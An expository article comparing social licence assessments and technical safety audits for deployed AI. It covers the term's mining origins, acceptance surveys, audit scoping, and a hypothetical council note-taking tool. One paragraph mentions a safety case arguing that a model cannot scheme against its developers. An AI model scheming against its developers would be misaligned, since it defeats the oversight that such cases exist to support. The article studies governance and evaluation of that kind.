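# Social licence assessments and technical safety audits for deployed AI

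## What a social licence assessment and a technical audit each certify

A social licence assessment is any structured procedure that measures and reports whether people accept a particular AI system, and on what conditions. A technical safety audit examines a system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria for performance, safety, security or bias. For example, a hospital that wants to use an AI tool to sort incoming patients by urgency could use a social licence assessment to find out whether the people affected accept the tool, and an audit to check whether it works safely.

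Social licence assessment gets its name from the mining industry, where companies speak of needing a "social licence to operate". This means the continuing approval of a project by the people it affects and by wider society. It is separate from legal permission, and those who give it can withdraw it. Technical auditing has older roots, in financial accounting and factory safety. It is easy to read too much into a good result from either, partly because of what the two practices were originally for.

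### Where the phrase came from

The usual account credits the term "social licence to operate" to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. In 1996 a waste dam failed at one of the company's mines in the Philippines, and toxic mud buried a village. At a World Bank meeting in March 1997, Cooney used the term to tell officials that mining companies needed the acceptance of local communities as well as permits. A rival account credits Henson Moore, who used the phrase in an American paper-industry magazine in October 1996.

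*Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) shows that neither man coined the phrase, as Moore told Vanclay in 2018. The earliest exact use Vanclay could find is in Florence Hamrick's doctoral thesis on education, examined in November 1995, which remarks that colleges hold something like a social licence to operate. A Shell director used the phrase in a speech in June 1996, and the head of National Australia Bank used it that August. All three used it in passing, as if it were already well known.

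The term "social licence to operate" grew out of a shorter phrase, "licence to operate". The shorter phrase appears fourteen times in the 1995 report of the Tomorrow's Company Inquiry, the Royal Society of Arts' investigation into the future of British business, where it means public confidence in the legitimacy of a company's conduct. Mark Goyder, who ran the Inquiry, remembers hearing it in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who thought that an idea already current in the extractive industries deserved wider use. Chemical companies were using it by 1993. Vanclay never identifies the inventor, and the record was corrected only very recently. IAIA's *Social Licence to Operate*, a reading list that Vanclay compiled in August 2024 for the International Association for Impact Assessment, still named Moore as the first user.

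Company directors were using the idea before scholars took it up, and they were candid about its purpose. Goyder wrote in 1993 that a business with good measures of its own conduct could show what it was achieving and "thus avoid regulation". Yet the Inquiry's report criticised old-fashioned companies for assuming that the law was an adequate guide to what the public would accept. From early on, then, people could use the phrase both to demand more of companies than the law did and to avoid regulation.

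### Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid

In 2011, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants to the mining industry, turned the metaphor into a model. They defined social licence as the level of approval that an organisation or project has from its stakeholders, so a company can have more or less of it. That definition is still influential. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) uses it because it is general enough to cover most of the others. Thomson and Boutilier's model is a pyramid of four levels with boundaries between them.

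On the bottom level people reject the project, and the company has no licence. The boundary above it is legitimacy, which means conformity to established legal, social or cultural norms, written or unwritten. A company that follows local rules when it engages with people may cross this boundary and reach acceptance, which may be only toleration. The next boundary is credibility, which means being believed. A company gains it through formal negotiation and clear agreement about who is responsible for what, and people who find the company credible may move from accepting the project to approving of it. The top boundary is trust, meaning a willingness to be vulnerable to loss through someone else's actions. Where collaboration and shared experience have built trust, people come to identify with the project and feel that it is partly theirs.

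In the hospital example, nurses who learn that management bought the triage tool without the consultation the hospital's own rules require will probably stay on the bottom level. A proper consultation might bring many of them to tolerate the tool. If management then agrees in writing that a nurse will check every patient the tool marks as low priority, and publishes monthly figures to show that this happens, toleration may become approval. At the level of identification, nurses would have helped to change the tool and would defend it to colleagues elsewhere.

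No step up in social licence depends directly on whether the tool sorts patients correctly. Its mistakes affect the licence only once people hear of them. Stuart and colleagues describe social licence as a product of individual perceptions, which people form from whatever information reaches them, including gossip and press reports.

The pyramid also has mixed empirical support. Boutilier and Thomson's *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate* derives the model from fifteen years of one Bolivian mine's history and reports a survey of the mine's stakeholders. Respondents rated about two dozen statements on a five-point scale. Their combined ratings matched what they said aloud for or against the mine, but the groups of statements meant to capture each level did not follow the order that the model predicts. Three years of refining the statements in Australia, Bolivia and Mexico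 produced a set of fifteen that did form cumulative levels, though the results led Boutilier and Thomson to modify the model. Because they revised the statements along the way, the later fit is weaker support for the levels than a first-time success would have been. An overall acceptance score has better support than a claim that a community has reached, say, the credibility boundary.

### What the critics object to

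The most common complaint about the social licence is that the term is vague. Stuart and colleagues reviewed more than thirty published accounts and found no agreement on what a social licence is or how to get one. Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, points out that even defining it as acceptance leaves open whether only neighbours have to accept or distant campaigners too, how much acceptance is enough when families who need the jobs disagree with people who want to protect the river, and what a government should do once the licence has gone. Boutilier, the pyramid's co-author, concedes part of this in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, writing that authors on the subject "repeatedly talk past one another". However, Breakey cites two other researchers who observed that community members seem to understand the term without difficulty.

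The more damaging criticism is about whose interests the idea serves. In *Social licence and mining*, Owen and Kemp (2013) read *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report from a large project on mining and sustainable development, as describing an industry that stakeholders distrusted and opponents threatened. They argue that social licence emerged as the industry's response to that opposition and as a means of keeping the sector viable. They grant that it raised the profile of social issues inside mining companies, but argue that its main failure is that it offers no development agenda for companies and communities to pursue together and no way to restore lost confidence. Vanclay's history partly supports them, since the phrase did come from company directors, although banks, chemical firms and a business inquiry used it as well as miners.

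Breakey describes companies that cite a fact or two, perhaps a certification standard they follow or a town hall meeting they held, and announce that they have a social licence. A certificate is evidence that an assessor found a standard met, but it doesn't show whether the neighbours approve. A subtler company takes the licence seriously, but only to work out how much misconduct the community will tolerate before causing trouble. On that understanding, the licence depends on people's power to stop the work, so Stuart and colleagues conclude that poor, divided or marginalised communities cannot withdraw it. An assessor who looked only for protest would therefore judge the weakest communities to be the most content.

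Communities can also abuse social licence. Breakey notes that they may be badly informed or self-interested, and that a loud minority can pass for the whole. Nothing obliges people who have made up their minds to join discussions or look at new evidence. New industries also tend to be treated more harshly than old ones, because people accept what they are used to. An unfamiliar AI tool may therefore meet more suspicion than an established practice that does more harm.

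Vanclay is aware of the criticisms of social licence but defends the concept because it helps explain how people experience a project. People who think a project is illegitimate suffer its effects differently from those who do not, and Vanclay cites studies of an oil-field village in the Netherlands and of communities around a Bolivian mine as cases where the concept was useful. Vanclay nevertheless treats social licence as only a metaphor, "certainly not something that should be measured". Vanclay also holds that it belongs to the community, so a company cannot simply assert that it has one, that it changes over time, and that the absence of protest does not show that anyone has granted it.

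This is hard to reconcile with social licence assessment. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) take the opposite view, that the concept must be measurable if managers are to use it. The two views are closer than they look, because a survey or public deliberation can measure acceptance, meaning how many people in a given group approve of or tolerate a system at a given time, and with what reservations. Acceptance is evidence about a social licence, but the licence itself is a continuing relationship that next month's news may alter. An assessor can report the measurement and still respect Vanclay's conditions, provided they leave the licence to the community and don't issue one to the company.

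### Audit, assurance and certification

Auditing also arose from distrust, in this case between owners and managers. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates its modern history to 1844, when a British statute required the directors of joint stock companies to issue audited accounts to their investors. Broadly, an audit is an independent examination of an entity, done to give an opinion on it. For AI, Mökander defines it as a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined standards, regulations or norms.

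Two conditions follow from this definition. The auditor must be operationally independent of whoever is being audited, even if both work for the same company, and a baseline must exist before the audit starts. The baseline may be a law, a technical benchmark or a set of voluntary principles. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check whether its use of AI in drug development matched its own published ethics principles. That is a proper audit, but passing it means something different from complying with a safety law. It is therefore hard to interpret a passed audit without knowing which baseline the auditor used.

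AI assurance covers the audits, tests, impact assessments and certificates that give others grounds for confidence in an AI system. Certification is narrower. It is an assessor's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. An audit may lead to a certificate, or it may end in a private list of faults. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms differently. It uses "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, usually after release and to find what is wrong, and "assurance" for work that covers both the outcomes and the processes behind them, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. The paper takes this distinction from business accounting, and acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for both.

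An audit's findings depend greatly on whether the auditor examined a product or an organisation, whatever the audit is called. In a product audit, which Mökander calls technology-oriented, the auditor gives a system many inputs and studies the outputs. The method comes from field experiments in social science. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded white or black, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used a similar method to show that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. An outsider can often run this sort of test without the company's permission, but the results seldom show where a fault came from.

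A process audit examines how an organisation trains staff, assembles data, tests a system before release and monitors it afterwards. The auditor needs the organisation's cooperation, but has a better chance of finding the cause of a problem. Kim and colleagues' own framework combines the two approaches. Assessors interview everyone from executives to end-users, score the work against a rubric of good practice, and examine data, models and test results. Kim and colleagues have tried the framework on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They assume that better processes cause better outcomes and don't try to show it. This premise is widely accepted and seems reasonable, but relying on it means that a certificate for a company's management system is only indirect evidence that any one of its products is safe.

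If older fields are a guide, a good audit justifies less confidence than its recipients tend to assume. Food safety audits have reduced outbreaks of illness without ending them, and Mökander warns that auditing can decline into box-ticking that gives a false sense of security. The accounting scholar Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Safety engineers add that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling, and comparatively few from broken components, so an audit of the triage tool's software alone could miss the most likely failure, a tired nurse who stops questioning its scores. A 2022 study by Alicia DeVos and colleagues, which Mökander reports, found that ordinary users could identify harmful behaviour in AI systems that formal testing had missed. Public objections may therefore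 contain safety evidence as well as opinion.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Even if patients and staff accept the hospital's tool and it meets every criterion in its audit, the hospital might still be wrong to use it. Philosophers of technology distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi 2016) defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts a new technology or merely tolerates it. Ethical acceptability concerns the moral questions the technology raises and whether it deserves approval, whether or not people approve of it. Taebi cites a warning from Ibo van de Poel, another philosopher of technology, about "the danger of equating acceptance with acceptability", and agrees with him that one has to explain how the two are related.

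A community's acceptance can rest on missing information and come from the wrong people, as in a case Taebi recounts about a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and communities did so. Enrichment plants are chemical plants, but they also carry radiological risks. The company did not explain these risks or present a quantitative assessment of them. It also consulted communities farther away instead of the people living closest to the proposed sites.

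Taebi lists other ways in which acceptance can mislead. The burdens may fall on people not yet born, or across a border. A community may agree because compensation amounts to a bribe, or after an unfair procedure. The extended example is a shared repository for the nuclear waste of several countries. A host country might agree willingly, but if willingness were the only test, waste would tend to move from richer countries to poorer ones, which are more open to the money. Dare (2023), in *The Normativity of Social Licence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the concept itself. Writers on social licence slide from the claim that a community approves of something to the claim that it ought to go ahead, and Dare argues that neither the licence metaphor nor the standard definitions justify that step. Approval is one factor to weigh and does not settle whether something should go ahead.

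Experts should not decide acceptability alone. Taebi is just as critical of ethicists who analyse risk without asking anyone who bears it. People have a right to know about risks that others impose on them, they hold a range of values that a democracy should take into account, and they often know things about local conditions that analysts do not. Taebi proposes wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. One revises people's judgements about particular cases, the principles that seem to lie behind those judgements, and broader moral theories in the light of one another until they cohere. Survey results count as evidence, but ethical argument can still override them.

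A technical audit also leaves moral questions open. In a hypothetical case, an auditor establishes that a triage tool wrongly marks 2% of urgent cases as routine, and that the baseline allows 3%. The audit doesn't settle whether 3% was a morally acceptable limit, or whether it matters that most of the errors affect patients who speak little English. The people who wrote the baseline either answered those questions or failed to ask them.

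### Social licence for AI

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) brought the mining term to AI in a 2022 essay. It argued that the principles of "responsible AI", such as fairness and human control, mainly dealt with technical failings, although companies assumed they would be enough. A company might have the legal right to use an algorithm and still lack society's permission. One example was the automated grading of British school-leavers in August 2020, which set off protests until the government told universities to ignore the results. BCG based a social licence for AI on three pillars: responsibility (people see the system as fair and transparent), benefit (they think its advantages at least equal its drawbacks) and a social contract (they trust the company to use AI and to answer for what it does).

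The essay repeated the Cooney story, and it has the weaknesses that critics had already found in mining. Its central insight, that a rigorously tested system will not win acceptance automatically, still holds. But its rule of thumb for handling stakeholders is for executives to find the lowest conditions of the least influential group and the highest expectations of the most influential, and to strike a balance between them. This builds inequality of power into the method. Where a system's benefits are not obvious, the essay assumes stakeholders will need persuading. Taebi had already complained of this habit of asking how to secure acceptance when it is more useful to ask why people withhold it.

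In a 2023 paper that Breakey introduces, Umair Ghori and Tarisa Yasin proposed using social licence to regulate autonomous weapons while the law has gaps. Civil society groups would specify which kinds of weapon lack public approval. By 2026, the idea had been applied to individual products through an AI Social Readiness label that draws on public deliberation.

The argument has meanwhile continued under other names, including legitimacy. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, objects that accounts of AI governance often treat safety audits and benchmarks as proof of acceptability. Abiri defines legitimacy as the widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. The main example is social media, which greatly widened people's access to information and to an audience, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the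 rules for speech. On this view, even a perfectly well-behaved AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. The remedy would be rules made in institutions that people already recognise, reasons they can follow, and a real chance to challenge decisions. A survey that asked only whether people like a tool would miss most of this, because someone can like a tool and still deny the company's right to make it compulsory.

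Zimmer (2026), in *Consigning Technology Acceptance to History*, is more sceptical of the whole vocabulary. Commentators now discuss whether the public will "accept" large language models, as they did with wind farms and power lines, and a field of "acceptance management" has developed to secure that acceptance. Zimmer points out that the concept has been criticised for as long as it has existed. The objection is strongest when the decision to deploy is already final. An assessment that can lead a deployer to change or drop a system serves a different purpose from one that measures how much persuasion is still needed, even if both use the same questionnaire.

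The table sets out the two assessments as a deployer would meet them.

| | Social licence assessment | Technical safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the people affected accept this system, and on what conditions? | Does the system, or the organisation running it, meet stated criteria for performance, safety, security or bias? |
| Evidence | Surveys, interviews, public deliberation, records of support and protest | Test results, code, data, records of how the organisation builds and monitors the system, staff interviews |
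| Assessor | Social researchers or a body that convenes members of the public | An auditor with operational independence, from inside or outside the company |
| Output | A report of how far a named group accepted the system at a given date, with its reservations | Findings against the criteria, sometimes with a certificate |

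## Deciding what is assessed and whose acceptance counts

Before either assessment can start, an auditor needs to know where the system begins and ends, and a social researcher needs to know which people to ask. These choices can determine the result, though they can look clerical and procurement staff may make them quickly. For example, a tool may pass an audit of its software but fail one that also covers how people use it at work, and most of a country may accept a tool that alarms the few thousand people who have to live with it.

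### Model, product, workflow, organisation

"The AI system" can refer to at least four things. A base model is the trained network, which one company may license to thousands of others. A product version is that model together with its instructions, filters, document sources and settings on a particular date. A workflow adds the people who supply the product's input and read its output, including anyone who reviews the output before it takes effect. The organisation is the company or public body that builds or runs all of this.

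Passing a safety audit does not show that a model will be safe once it is built into a product. Many products let a model look up documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that this can make answers less safe. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time on its own and 7.9% of the time with retrieval, even when the documents it retrieved were safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan (2026) made the comparison on five open models with tighter controls. Each model received harmful requests with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with related documents that did not, or with random harmless ones. Models that behaved safely without retrieval did not always do so with it. Harmless documents made some models less safe but not others, so a deployer can't estimate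 a product's safety by subtracting a fixed amount from the base model's score.

Results can also change when people use the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through the scenarios with one of those models or with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people without one. Many left symptoms out of their first message, and others saw the right condition on the screen but did not pick it. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing a model alone could not have revealed this problem. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most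 safety evaluations still test isolated prompts and responses, and often fail to predict how a deployment will go.

A model's failed assessment doesn't show that the whole system is unsafe either, since strong controls around a worrying model can keep the risk low. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of judging the whole by one part. They focus on the companies that build the most capable models. Such a company may control its flagship product well while a customer runs a custom version with weaker guardrails, or protect its public interface while thieves can reach the model's files. They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit to assess.

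That is a good answer to their question of whether a developer has its risks under control. It helps a hospital less, because an audit of the developer cannot show how nurses use the product on a night shift. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-offs at each level. Tests of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance, such as who may approve a release, are cheap and stay valid longer, but good governance does not directly constrain what the software does. These rankings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, though they fit the experiments above.

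For a deployer, a reasonable assessment boundary is the smallest one that includes everything the deployer relies on for safety. If the case that a triage tool is safe depends on a nurse checking every patient the tool marks as low priority, that check is part of the system, and the auditor has to observe the nurses as well as test the software.

### Several communities, several licences

It makes more sense to think of many social licences, granted at different levels from a single household up to society as a whole, than of one licence granted by "the community". In forestry, for example, a manager in Tasmania or New Brunswick deals with neighbours, regional environmental groups, and a wider public that knows the industry mainly through the media. Each of them can give or withhold approval separately.

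Social licences at different levels can conflict. People in some farming districts accept chemical sprays that people elsewhere object to, and a local worry about firebreaks may get no attention in a national argument about native forests. Local approval also does not add up to national approval. One Tasmanian resident who had feared the forest managers was satisfied after a discussion with them, even though she did not get everything she asked for. But such talks reach few people (one manager expected about ten replies to a hundred letters), and the media rarely report them.

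Even people in the same town can disagree about whether to accept a project. For *Fragmented Voices, Unified Principles*, Taylor interviewed 51 supporters and opponents of three disputed projects: a South African wind farm, a shale gas site in Yorkshire and a Scottish golf course. Local residents were divided by race, class and family history. Some groups that claimed to speak for residents had appointed themselves, and the companies had set up others. At the gas site, many people in the protest camp called themselves community protectors although they had come from far away. The largest group in all three places was probably people who were undecided, indifferent, or felt powerless and said nothing.

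Whoever runs the consultation must decide how to treat such people, and the decision can be self-serving. The golf course's promoters excluded everyone outside the county, although the site was near the border. They also balloted a large part of the community, mostly in areas that favoured the course, and 70% either voted against it or did not vote. That combined figure doesn't show whether people rejected the course or were indifferent to it.

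Physical distance is a poor guide to whose acceptance of an AI system counts. The people most like a mine's neighbours are those about whom the system produces a score, a record or a decision. They often have not chosen the system and may be unable to avoid it. Users have usually chosen it, or at least operate it. Staff have to work with it and catch its errors, and they may fear for their jobs. The general public pays for it if it is a public service, and any member of the public might be subject to it one day.

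There is a fair argument for starting with the general public. A small affected group may be badly informed or protecting its own interest, as Breakey observed of communities in general, and a public body answers to everybody. But most of the public will never bear the consequences of a mistake. An assessor can include both groups, provided the report gives a separate result for each. Separate results let each group be heard without giving either a veto.

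### Whom developers involve

In practice, developers mostly ask the people who will buy or operate the product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems and interviews with ten of them. The documents mostly recommended involving stakeholders to shift some power to affected communities and to understand the setting better. When asked about one specific system they had worked on, 58% of survey respondents said they had involved typical end-users and 23% said they had involved experts in the field.

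Only 4% of the 130 developers sampled had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. These percentages are about five and 36 people, so at most about one in seven of the developers who said their system affected the public had involved it. Eleven percent had involved people who were affected but did not use the system, while 32% said their system affected such people. Developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

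The sample was not representative. Most respondents came through the paid survey platform Prolific, 84% lived in Europe, and 82% were men. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it, and the true rates may be even lower. The interviews suggest reasons for the low rates. Eight of the ten interviewees said outside involvement came mainly at late stages, when there was something to show, and eight said stakeholders' wishes could conflict with commercial interests. Only 11% of survey respondents gave "agency" for affected people as a reason for involving anyone.

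### A ledger of who said what about which version

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, makes a related complaint that public bodies consult people about AI and nobody can then show what the consultation changed. Mushkani proposes a participation ledger, a machine-readable record designed to make later tampering detectable. Each contribution, such as a workshop comment, a rating or a report of harm, would get an entry giving its date and context, the contributor's role, how organisers recruited them, what they consented to, what they were paid and how others may reuse the material. The entry would also link to any change that developers made in response, to the version they changed, and to a test that can be rerun on later versions.

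Mushkani's example is a tool that draws proposed public spaces. Workshop participants notice that its pictures leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The developers fix this and turn the complaint into a test. If a later version fails the test, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher" that pauses the feature until the developers repair it. The people who contributed the test earn a credit, which an organisation may convert into payment.

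The ledger is useful for scoping because it ties each opinion to a role and a version. This would make it harder to pass off a facilitator's view as a resident's, or comments on last year's product as approval of this year's. It is still only a design. Mushkani worked from the documents of four urban planning projects and checked that sample entries fitted the format, but has not run the ledger on a live system. Only one of the four projects had properly documented its payment terms, and none had fully documented which contributions led to which changes. A voucher has force only where an organisation has agreed to honour it. The records might expose people who complained, and an organisation could fill in every field without conceding anything.

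### A note-taker for social care

Suppose an English council wants to use AI to write up needs assessments, the meetings at which a social worker finds out what help a person requires. The software records the meeting and drafts a summary, which the social worker corrects and files. *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, by the British research foundation Nesta, describes one such tool, Magic Notes, which more than 100 councils were piloting when Nesta asked the public about it.

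The candidate systems are the four from before:

- the language model, though Magic Notes mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time and also used Google's Gemini and others, depending on the council;
- the product, though each council has its own templates for the summaries, so a test in one council may not cover another;
- the workflow, including the social worker's check;
- the organisations, meaning the supplier and also the council department that trains staff and sets their caseloads.

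The people whose acceptance might count include all adult residents, social workers, people who receive assessments, and the relatives who care for them. They also include people who never agreed to anything, such as a neighbour mentioned in the conversation. Some groups may need separate attention because speech recognition is less accurate for certain accents and speech disorders. The users are the social workers, so a developer could consult its users conscientiously without meeting anyone whose care depends on the notes.

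Two honest assessors can reach opposite results if one assesses the procedure as the council adopted it, in which a social worker checks every summary, and the other assesses practice in the busiest teams, where staff check about one in ten. Suppose the software puts a serious error into 5% of drafts, a careful check catches four errors out of five, and the council tolerates serious errors in 2% of filed notes. Under the official procedure, 1% of notes contain a serious error, so the system passes. In the busy teams, the figure is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%, so it fails.

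Acceptance could split in the same way. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?*, surveyed 1,127 carers in England, each randomly assigned one of three accounts of the same meeting. The social worker either typed notes, used an AI summary and checked it, or used an AI summary unchecked. The carers then said whether the process gave the social worker enough information for a fair decision. For the checked summary, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 42.9 percentage points, slightly more than for typed notes (38.6). For the unchecked summary, those who disagreed were ahead by 14.2 points. Because the software was the same and the accounts were randomly assigned, the difference between the two AI results comes from the missing check. However, the carers were reacting to a short fictional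 account, and a person in a real assessment may never find out whether anyone checked the summary.

Both scopes are defensible. The council needs the busy-team result, which covers what people get, to decide whether it can carry on as it is. It also needs the official-procedure result, which covers what it has promised, to judge whether enforcing its own rule would solve the problem.

### Signs of a bad scope

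The easiest sign that an assessment's scope is unclear is a vague description of the system. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that one of its models could not scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind also gave few details of which teams would use the model or for what. A council's supplier could leave the same points unclear.

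Another sign is a population chosen because it is easy to reach. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports on interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held with 39 social workers at 17 councils. The institute found that assessments of these tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. Councils can easily reach their own social workers, who can give useful information about how many hours they saved but can't say whether the people they met felt heard. The interviewees also disagreed about who was responsible for oversight, so some councils may not know which workflow they are running.

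A large survey can include the people a tool affects and still hide their views. In a hypothetical national survey of 1,000 adults, 40 receive social care. If 80% of the other 960 approve of the note-taker but only 35% of the 40 do, the headline approval figure is 78%, even though most care recipients do not approve. Forty people are also too few for a precise estimate, so an assessor who wants one has to recruit more care recipients on purpose. Nesta did this on a small scale, convening 36 people who received care alongside 101 members of the public and publishing the care recipients' results in a separate report.

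## Measuring acceptance with surveys

A survey measures acceptance as a number by asking many people the same questions and combining their answers. Researchers surveyed acceptance of mines and pipelines before anyone did so for AI tools. Those earlier surveys show how much the number depends on what the questions are about, who answers them and what respondents have just read.

### Statements and scores

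The best-known scale grew out of the mining consultants' pyramid. Boutilier (2017), in *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, describes putting agree-or-disagree statements to stakeholders of mining and infrastructure projects in several countries over several years. Boutilier then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, to cut the list to 12 statements that seemed to measure a single thing. To check the scale, Boutilier compared its scores with qualitative judgements of each project's licence and looked at whether the scores helped companies plan how to lower their risk from opposition. A scale could help with that planning without describing the opponents' views very well. Tănase (2025), in *Evaluating and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, reports that the scale's benchmarks are based on more than 2,000 interviews, but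 that no method has won general acceptance across industries.

Dumbrell (2022), in *Social licence in natural resource dependent industries*, used 15 statements of this kind to measure acceptance of a gas pipeline that the company SEA Gas runs under farmland in south-eastern Australia. Interviewers asked landholders how much they agreed with statements such as "SEA Gas treats everyone fairly" and "Our community needs the cooperation of SEA Gas to protect the environment", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The pipeline's score, the average of the answers, was 3.40. On Boutilier's benchmarks, this is a high level of acceptance or tolerance, below approval.

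An average score can hide disagreement. A score of 3.4 could mean that nearly everyone is mildly content, or that 60% of people answered 5 and the other 40% answered 1. The pipeline's landholders gave fairly similar answers to each statement, but a reader could not have known that from the score alone. A score near the middle can also reflect uncertainty, because Dumbrell counted "unsure" as a 3, the same as "neither agree nor disagree". For the statement that SEA Gas shares decision-making with governments, the average was 3.13 and nobody answered below 3, so nearly all the landholders must have been neutral or unsure. Patients asked whether a hospital listens to concerns about its triage software would probably answer similarly, so an assessor should report the "unsure" answers separately.

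Dumbrell also tested whether the answers fell into the pyramid's four predicted levels, but they fell into two groups, one about how the company treats local people (average 3.51) and one about economic benefits (3.30). In the pyramid's later version, economic benefits are the lowest level, so they should be the easiest to secure, but they scored lower. Dumbrell explains that these landholders put up with the pipeline without getting the jobs or the gas. Only 126 of the 592 landholders took part, and a larger sample might have fitted the model better. Still, Boutilier and Thomson had trouble with the levels in their own early data too, and the pipeline result is a good reason not to report which "level" a project has reached.

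The more serious limitation for AI is that most of these statements are about the company. People can trust a hospital, think it treats everyone fairly, and still not want software to decide how long they wait. The hospital would score well on Boutilier's scale, because the scale treats trust in the organisation as part of the licence. To measure acceptance of the tool, assessors have to ask about it directly.

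### What acceptance depends on

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, separate trust from acceptance and study how one leads to the other. Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, collected data in an Australian mining region at more than one time. They measured how much people thought the mine damaged social infrastructure (shared services and facilities), the quality of people's contact with company staff, and procedural fairness, meaning whether people felt the company dealt with them fairly. All three affected acceptance through trust. People who reported less damage, better contact and fairer treatment trusted the company more, and people who trusted it were more accepting of the mine.

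This result comes from path analysis, which estimates several relationships together, including how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. If each extra point on a fairness scale goes with 0.4 of a point more trust, and each extra point of trust goes with 0.5 of a point more acceptance, then fairness has an indirect effect on acceptance of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of a point. However, the researcher chooses the direction of each effect. People who already trust a mining company may judge its staff to be fair because of that trust, and the data could look much the same. Collecting data over time makes the order of events clearer, but an unmeasured factor, such as a relative's job at the mine, could still raise both trust and acceptance.

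Researchers changed the model when they applied it to whole countries, where most people never meet anyone from a mining company. For *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. They asked about distributional fairness (whether the benefits of mining are shared fairly), procedural fairness, and confidence in the rules and institutions that govern the industry. Each affected acceptance both directly and through trust, but their importance varied by country. A hospital therefore can't assume that what won acceptance for a similar AI tool abroad will win it at home.

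*Trends in community wellbeing and local attitudes to coal seam gas development* (Walton, Scovell and colleagues, 2025) reports the fourth round of a CSIRO telephone survey in two farming regions of Queensland, after rounds in 2014, 2016 and 2018. The 2014 round is called the baseline, but the gas industry already had 5,618 wells in the area, so the survey recorded what people thought during a construction boom rather than before the industry arrived. Councils make the same mistake with software if they run their first survey halfway through a pilot.

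To find out what changes acceptance, as opposed to what goes along with it, a researcher has to change something and see what happens. McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018), in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, did this with letters. They asked 1,221 people in regional Australia to imagine living near a proposed project and to read a letter about it from an invented company. At random, the project was an iron ore mine, a coal mine, a mine for "tech metals" or a coal seam gas development. The letter also came in four versions, again at random:

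- a basic letter, which described the project and invited the reader to an information session;
- the basic letter with a paragraph on benefits, citing independent research that predicted 200 to 400 lasting local jobs;
- the basic letter with a longer passage on governance, which described government oversight and promised a committee with a majority of local members and public minutes;
- a letter with all of this.

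Readers then rated on a seven-point scale whether they would tolerate, accept, approve of and embrace the project, and their acceptance score was the average of the four answers. The jobs paragraph somewhat improved people's view of the benefits (5.2 against 5.0) but had no significant effect on trust or acceptance. The governance passage raised trust in the company from 4.0 to 4.3 and acceptance from 4.2 to 4.4, and slightly reduced people's intention to oppose the project. Putting both in one letter added nothing further. The governance passage was much longer than the jobs paragraph. McCrea and colleagues think its content mattered more than its length, but their design can't fully separate the two.

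In a path model fitted to the same answers, perceived benefits had the largest total effect on acceptance. This is compatible with the experiment, in which telling people about benefits didn't make them more accepting. The jobs paragraph moved people's view of the benefits by only 0.2 of a point, so even a strong link from benefits to acceptance would have produced a change too small to detect. It is also possible that people believe in mining's benefits because they already like mining. The path model can't rule this out, so the experiment is the better guide for deciding what to do.

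The effects of all the letters were small compared with the differences between people. Acceptance averaged 4.63 in Western Australia and 4.01 in New South Wales, a gap about three times the effect of the governance passage. An assessor's choice of respondents may therefore affect the results more than the information the assessor gives them.

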